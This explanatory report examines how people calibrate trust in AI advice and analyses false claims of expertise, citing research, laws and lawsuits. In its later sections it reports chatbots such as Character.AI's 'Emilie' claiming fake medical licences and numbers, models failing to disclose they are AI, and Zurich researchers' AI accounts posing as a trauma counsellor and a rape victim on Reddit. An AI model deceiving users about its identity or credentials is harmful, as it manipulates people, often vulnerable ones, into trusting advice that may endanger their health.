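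In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Accurate AI answers seemed more trustworthy with the doctor label than with the AI label, but the doctor label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones. This is only a hint that a title helps most when the content is good, because the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the two effects differ.

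### Warnings about the whole system

The simplest remedy is to tell users that the agent can be wrong. The German researchers who used the sunscreen chat tested a disclaimer on 508 people before they compared a chatbot with a scientist. Half of the participants read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect that mattered.

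Many participants may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about it, but excluding those who failed did not change the result. Everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so any fall in trust would have been a mistake, and the experiment could not have shown better calibration. Jones and colleagues' participants had also read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 89% of them.

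More detailed warnings lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 384 Americans cards describing the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Another 116 people saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. Both groups then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while explaining why models make such errors had no clear additional effect.

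This fall in trust was broad, with people less inclined to believe the models, share information with them or follow their advice. But they felt no more confident about when to use a model (3.85 with the cards, 3.97 without). In comments, many said they would verify important information, but few explained what they would check or how.

Some results suggest that trust fell where it was least deserved. Without the cards, people who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted AI most, and the cards narrowed this gap. The cards also reduced people's preference for AI over web search when they had medical questions, but not when they wanted company. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone got better at telling good answers from bad ones, so the cards may simply have made people more suspicious of both.

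### Marking doubtful answers

A warning attached to a particular answer could do better if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment in which 5,151 American users of AI each saw one answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

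People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence marks had about the same effect on right answers as on wrong ones, so people took the marks at face value. Marks that always matched the truth should therefore widen the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still small. Marks that did not match the truth would lower trust in right answers as much as in wrong ones.

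Users may also misread the marks. In interviews for the same project, some people took a confidence of 85% to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to.

Bo and colleagues tested a finer version on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. GPT-4o's advice was wrong on about half the logic questions. For one group, the researchers highlighted in red the words the model was least sure of. On the logic questions, this group followed less of the bad advice but also appeared to follow less of the good, and their reliance ratio did not reliably improve. On the bean task, they were less likely to adopt good advice in full. Leaving out the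 model's final answer, so that people had to work it out from its reasoning, had similar drawbacks and made the tasks take longer.

### Prompts to check

Bo and colleagues showed another group a reminder, under every piece of advice, to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the logic questions, this was the only remedy that significantly improved the reliance ratio. People followed less of the bad advice while still following the good advice. In the bean task, the reminder made people shift their answers less towards the advice but did not improve the ratio.

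One success among several comparisons could be due to chance, but another plausible explanation is that people can recheck a logical argument but cannot count beans hidden inside a jar. If so, a reminder helps only users who have some way to check. The woman with the sleeping tablets cannot check the pharmacology herself, so "ask your pharmacist" would help her more than "verify this information".

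In everyday use, warnings about chatbot replies have changed what people think more than what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that used a second language model to review each reply and flag problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented information. The tool hid the flags in the first week and showed them in the second. Users' ratings of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, while their overall trust hardly changed. They did not report checking replies more often, for example by verifying important information elsewhere. If anything, they reported checking less, although the two surveys asked about different periods.

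The tool flagged 44% of replies in the second week, which is too many for most people to follow up. Elangovan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether users' trust fell more for wrong replies than for correct ones, so the study can't show whether the flags improved calibration.

Checking does not guarantee a better answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet some still relied on wrong answers. Participants who highly trusted the chatbot sometimes asked it to confirm its own answers.

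### Feedback that arrives in time

Quick feedback has the best evidence for lowering trust in a bad adviser without lowering it in a good one. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, it cut the always-wrong adviser's success in conversation from 48% to 21% and raised the always-right adviser's from 38% to 67%. But it taught people only which adviser to trust, not which answers, so it cannot protect them when a good adviser is wrong.

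Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often missing or misleading. Suppose the woman's two tablets are dangerous together but cause a serious reaction in only one person in twenty. Nineteen out of twenty people who follow the chatbot's advice will feel fine, conclude that the advice was right, and trust it more.

The company knows more about the chatbot's accuracy than any single user, because it can test the chatbot on questions with known answers. It could make the chatbot more accurate, as Costello and colleagues did with an instruction that also weakened their model's case for conspiracies. It could also show users how often the chatbot has been right about drug interactions. Users don't get this information from a label saying the chatbot is AI, and such labels have left persuasiveness unchanged. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems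 that researchers described as more accurate, so users would probably take the figure into account. The woman would learn more from it than from the word "pharmacist", if someone other than the company had checked it.

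## Judging false claims of expertise: manipulation, harm and law

The company in the sleeping tablet example could have its chatbot claim to be a licensed pharmacist instead of publishing the chatbot's record. This lie is a clear candidate for manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. A chatbot that only sounds like a pharmacist, or plays one in a story, is harder to judge.

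### A working test

A tester can ask three things about a claim of expertise:

1. Is the claim about the speaker false?
2. Was its purpose to make the listener accept something?
3. Would the listener's change of mind survive learning the truth?

An agent manipulates a listener if it falsely claims expertise to get her to accept what it says, and she changes her mind because of that claim. If she would keep her new view after learning that the claim was false, the agent still lied, but something else persuaded her.

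Purpose is hard to establish for a machine. A language model may produce a false credential because it fits the character it is playing, without any plan to persuade. The tester can instead check whether the people responsible wrote the claim into the agent's instructions or left it in place after learning of it. It also helps to consider what the claim does in the conversation, since a licence number, for example, has little use except to show that the speaker can be trusted.

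A tester can measure whether a change of mind would survive without the false title. Suppose the company gives everyone the same answers, but tells half the people that a licensed pharmacist wrote them and tells the other half the truth. If belief rises by 12 points with the false title and 9 points without it, about three-quarters of the average effect did not depend on the lie. Since labels often have weak effects, much of an agent's influence may survive without a false one. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. The 3-point difference could mean that the title moved everyone 3 points further, or that it moved one person in ten 30 points further.

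Telling the second group the truth from the start is better than revealing it to everyone afterwards. People who discover a deception may be angry enough to reject good arguments along with the false title, which would make the lie look more important than it was.

The test covers only deception. An agent can also exploit a person's weakness without saying anything false, for example by pressing a frightened patient to decide at once. A tester has to look for that separately.

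### Four displays of authority

| What the agent does | Is it false? | Is it meant to win acceptance? | Would the change of mind survive the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a licence it does not have | Yes | Usually | Not if the listener relied on the licence |
| Sounds expert without the knowledge | It implies knowledge that is missing | Depends on why it talks that way | Only as far as its reasons were sound |
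| Cites an irrelevant study | Yes, about the evidence | Yes if added for show, no if a mistake | Not if the listener relied on the citation |
| Plays a doctor because the user asked | Not to a user who knows it is a game | No | Yes, because the user already knows the truth |

The expert tone is the hardest of these to classify. Language models sound professional about almost everything, so the tone alone is weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive. The tone is manipulative if the company knows from testing that its chatbot is often wrong about drug interactions and still instructs it to sound certain. A company that never tested the chatbot was careless and should test it.

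An irrelevant citation misrepresents the evidence and suggests that the speaker has read a study and found that it supports the claim. A model may attach one by mistake, or because training on users' votes rewarded such citations. In the second case, nobody would have intended the deception at first, but developers who discovered the pattern and kept it would be responsible for it.

Role-play is harmless while the user knows that it is role-play, but the user may stop pretending partway through. Someone who began a story about a doctor may ask in earnest whether to stop taking a tablet, in words that would also fit the story. The agent can leave the role for a sentence whenever its answer could affect a real decision, which barely disrupts the story.

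### A psychiatrist called Emilie

The most detailed public example comes from Character.AI, a website and app where people talk with user-created characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes an investigator's conversation with one of these characters. He opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

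The character, Emilie, also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a specialist in the UK. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it replied "I actually am licensed in PA" and supplied the number PS306189, which is not a valid licence to practise medicine there. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. That figure does not show how many people used the character, or how many of them wanted medical help rather than a story.

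The claims were false, and the answer about the licence would reassure anyone deciding whether to trust the advice. But the description invites the user to play a patient, and a user who wanted a story would expect a fictional psychiatrist to say yes. A depressed user in Philadelphia could have asked the same question because she needed to know, and the reply that was fiction for the first user could manipulate her. The investigator was checking the claim, not seeking treatment, so his conversation cannot show whether the claimed licence changed anyone's mind.

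Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets courts stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. According to the Pennsylvania Medical Society (2026), which supports the state's suit, the Act also makes it unlawful for a person or an entity to claim to be a licensed medical professional without the credentials. The state is seeking a cease-and-desist order and a preliminary injunction, which is a court order that would apply while the case continues, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

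Character Technologies, the company behind the site, responds that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that prominent disclaimers accompany every chat. The law firm Dechert summarises part of its argument as being that a user who knows an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument is stronger against someone seeking compensation, who would usually have to show reliance, than against a state enforcing a rule about who may claim a licence. A notice that everything is made up also may not outweigh a character's direct reply that its licence is real, especially since, in experiments, general disclaimers have had little effect on trust.

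The company has a stronger argument about who made the claim. A user created Emilie, and there is no sign that the company wanted the character to invent a licence. But the company's model wrote the reply, and the company could have tested whether its medical characters invented licences. *No AI Law, No Problem*, an article by the law firm Duane Morris, notes that Pennsylvania relies on a decades-old licensing law, not an AI statute. The court therefore faces the new question of whether a company practises medicine by running a character that claims to be a doctor.

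### The case after the bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). US bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but not those that governments bring to enforce laws protecting the public, so the filing did not by itself end Pennsylvania's case. The case appears to be undecided. Moen (2026) surveyed chatbot-harm cases up to 25 October in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found only one substantive ruling, in a different case against the same company.

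The sale of the company may matter more to Emilie's users than the lawsuit, because an order against Character Technologies would not necessarily bind a buyer. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to consider what they called outstanding safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions they want any buyer to meet, which include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys and ending misleading claims about whether characters are human.

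*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard sale contract the company filed in November contained none of the states' nine conditions. The court could still add them when it approves a sale. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The firm plans to keep the platform running, with users' characters and chat histories intact. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

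### Other chatbots with false licences

Other chatbots have behaved like Emilie. White (2026), in *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes a test that the news organisation Spotlight PA ran in June, a month after Pennsylvania announced its suit. A reporter chose a ready-made character or wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave false licence numbers. In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

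The examples differ in how far the user prompted the false claim. "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie was a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers. It suggested depression, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as 12345. The Replika character at first said that it couldn't give medical advice and told the reporter to see a healthcare provider. It gave a false licence only after the reporter instructed it that it was a doctor. This is much closer to requested role-play, although a teenager or someone in distress might still take the claim as real.

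The developers who replied to Spotlight PA said their products were for entertainment or conversation, not medical care. Kindroid explained that a model playing a physician invents a licence number as it would any other detail of the role, and cannot look anything up in the state's registry. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that users cannot treat such an answer as information and that the company could have predicted the problem. Spotlight PA's test shows that these chatbots can make the claim, but one reporter's conversations cannot show how often they do.

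A larger audit, *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025), measured how often models disclose that they are AI when given a professional role. Diep gave 16 openly available models roles such as neurosurgeon and financial adviser and asked how they had acquired their expertise, in 19,200 trials. When first asked, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI 30.8% of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon did so 3.5% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 73.6%. Model size did not reliably predict disclosure, as one model with 14 billion parameters disclosed 61.4% of the time and another with 70 billion only 4.1%.

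A model that doesn't disclose that it is an AI has not necessarily claimed a licence, and these models were following an instruction to play the role. But nobody had asked for fiction, and people naturally check someone's expertise by asking about their training. The variation between roles can also mislead users, because someone whose financial chatbot readily admits to being a program may assume that a medical one would too. A company therefore needs to test its own model with the exact title it plans to use.

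### False identities on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a field experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and claimed invented professions and experience to people who had not agreed to take part. According to the forum's moderators, one account posed as a trauma counsellor, another as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments.

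*Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft that the researchers later decided not to publish, reported that the AI comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. This difference does not measure the effect of the false identities, because the researchers randomly varied whether the model received information about the person it was arguing with, not whether it claimed a profession or an experience. Whether a comment contained such a claim probably depended on the topic, which could also affect how easily the poster was persuaded. In a discussion of sexual violence, for example, the model might be more likely to pose as a victim, and the poster might be unusually willing, or unwilling, to reconsider.

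The comparison with ordinary users does not show the effect of a claimed identity either, because the AI's arguments differed from the users' in content and in the effort behind them. All the AI accounts also passed as human, so the effect of hiding that the writer was an AI is mixed with the effect of claiming a trauma counsellor's training. To isolate the effect of the claim, the researchers would have had to post the same comment with and without the sentence that made it.

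The invented claim to be a counsellor meets the first two conditions of the test, because it was false and the comment was meant to change someone's mind. Finding out whether the posters would keep their new views would have meant telling them the truth and asking them again. The deception was wrong even if every poster would have kept the new view, because the posters had not agreed to it.

### Advice that causes harm without a false title

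Bad advice can do serious harm even when the adviser claims no credentials. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he argues that the chatbot went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that Winters also alleges ChatGPT often couched its advice in spiritual guidance.

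CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a second lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health. In October 2026, at least eight states brought consumer-protection suits against OpenAI. Levy's (2026) *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* reports that Iowa's suit includes an allegation of dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company works with outside experts who review its policies and the model's behaviour. No court has ruled on whether any of these allegations are true.

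Winters's central complaint, as CBS News describes it, is about the advice itself, not a false licence. If ChatGPT gave him sincere but wrong reasons, that would not count as manipulation under the test, although the harm could be far worse than any Emilie is known to have caused. If it used his faith to make doubtful advice easier to accept, it may have exploited a weakness in his judgement, which the test does not cover. Manipulation and harm need separate tests because an agent can cause either without the other.

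### What the law forbids

Professional licensing laws generally restrict both who can use a title and who can do the work. In Pennsylvania, a chatbot's claim to be a licensed doctor is enough to break the law if the court accepts that the company is responsible for the claim. A chatbot that makes no such claim could still break the law by practising medicine. Winters's lawsuit depends on the distinction between medical information and medical practice, which is uncertain when the speaker is a program.

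Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist* describes AB 489, a California law specifically about AI chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals. Developers and operators may not use words in an AI system's advertising or replies that imply a licensed person is providing the advice. The law also extends the state's existing restrictions on professional titles to AI. For the company with the tablet chatbot, "licensed pharmacist" would clearly be illegal in California. "AI pharmacist" would be risky because it still uses a protected title, even though it makes clear that the adviser is a machine. If the chatbot answered confidently about drug interactions without using a title, it would not break this law unless something else about the answer implied a licensed human.

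*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Nevada's law is largely about what a provider may claim, and forbids companies to represent that an AI system can provide mental health care. Illinois goes further and restricts the activity itself by reserving therapy for licensed professionals, so an unlicensed chatbot that conducts therapy can break the law there even if it says at the start that it is a machine.

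In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Like the manipulation test, this depends on whether the person would have decided the same way without the deception. But because the Act also sets a threshold of harm, an agent that sells someone a useless but harmless vitamin by claiming a licence it doesn't have might fall outside Article 5. The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

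| Law | Explicit false credential | Authoritative manner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | Yes, if the company is responsible for the claim | Only if the advice amounts to practising medicine |
| California's AB 489 | Yes, for health professions | Only if it implies a licensed human |
| Nevada's limits on AI therapy | Yes, for mental health care | Only if it amounts to a claim to provide care |
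| Illinois's limits on AI therapy | Yes, if the chatbot offers therapy | Yes, if the chatbot conducts therapy |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Yes, if it distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | Rarely, and only if it is deceptive or manipulative and meets the same conditions |

General consumer-protection law fills some of the gaps because it prohibits misleading business practices in any industry. It could apply to a company that advertises expertise its chatbot lacks. It is less suited to cases where only the chatbot's confident tone suggests expertise, since a court would have to decide what that tone implied about the chatbot.

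### How strict the rules should be

Supporters of stricter enforcement point out that old laws already forbid people to fake a medical licence. The Consumer Federation of America argues in *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026) that governments should enforce their laws whatever technology someone uses to break them. A patient can rarely judge a diagnosis herself, so she depends on the licence to show that someone has checked the adviser's training and can punish misconduct. A false licence number makes her think she has that protection when she doesn't. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA she doubts that disclaimers get through to users.

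The same reasoning might seem to justify rules against chatbots sounding authoritative. A company barred from calling its chatbot "licensed" could still tell it to speak like a consultant, and people respond to confident wording. New York's Senate Bill S7263 is broad. As drafted, it would make companies liable for chatbot advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even if they notify users that they are talking to a machine.

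The main drawback of such a rule is that people would lose good advice. In a study that Kraschnewski co-authored, participating physicians judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76% of the time. She told Spotlight PA that the models' error rate is more than double that of an average physician. That is a reason to see a doctor, but for someone who can't, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or a guess. A company that faces liability for every substantive answer may stop answering. A rule that only forced chatbots to hedge every answer would also put people off good advice.

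Fiction needs some protection too. Novelists write doctors who claim to be licensed, and medical students could practise difficult conversations with a simulated consultant. A ban on every character with a professional title, which is close to what the attorneys general want from Character.AI's buyer, would remove these uses along with Emilie. The states have a practical reason to ask for such a ban, since a platform with millions of users cannot easily tell which of them are role-playing. But the narrower rule, that a character must tell the truth when someone sincerely asks about its qualifications, would prevent the deception while restricting fiction much less. Models would sometimes misjudge sincerity, so they should give the true answer when in doubt.

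American companies can also object on free-speech grounds. Character Technologies did so when Megan Garcia sued it, alleging that its app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. The company argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive information from AI, and MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that it sought an immediate appeal. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Moen explains that the parties settled, so the question remains open.

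Even if the output is speech, a rule against false credentials could probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, after a member of a local water board falsely claimed the Medal of Honor. The majority objected that the law punished the lie itself, whatever its purpose or effect. They left room for laws against fraud and against impersonating officials, where the liar gains something or the lie damages trust the public depends on. A false claim to hold a medical licence that wins a patient's acceptance looks more like those cases than like a boast at a meeting. A rule against sounding authoritative would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict true statements along with false ones and nobody could say precisely what it prohibited.

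The case for banning explicit false credentials is therefore much stronger than the case for regulating tone. A claim to hold a licence is easy to check against a register, and a chatbot can say it has none without becoming less informative. The company with the tablet chatbot could comply by instructing it to say, whenever it is asked about its qualifications, that it is a program and not a pharmacist, and then testing whether it does.
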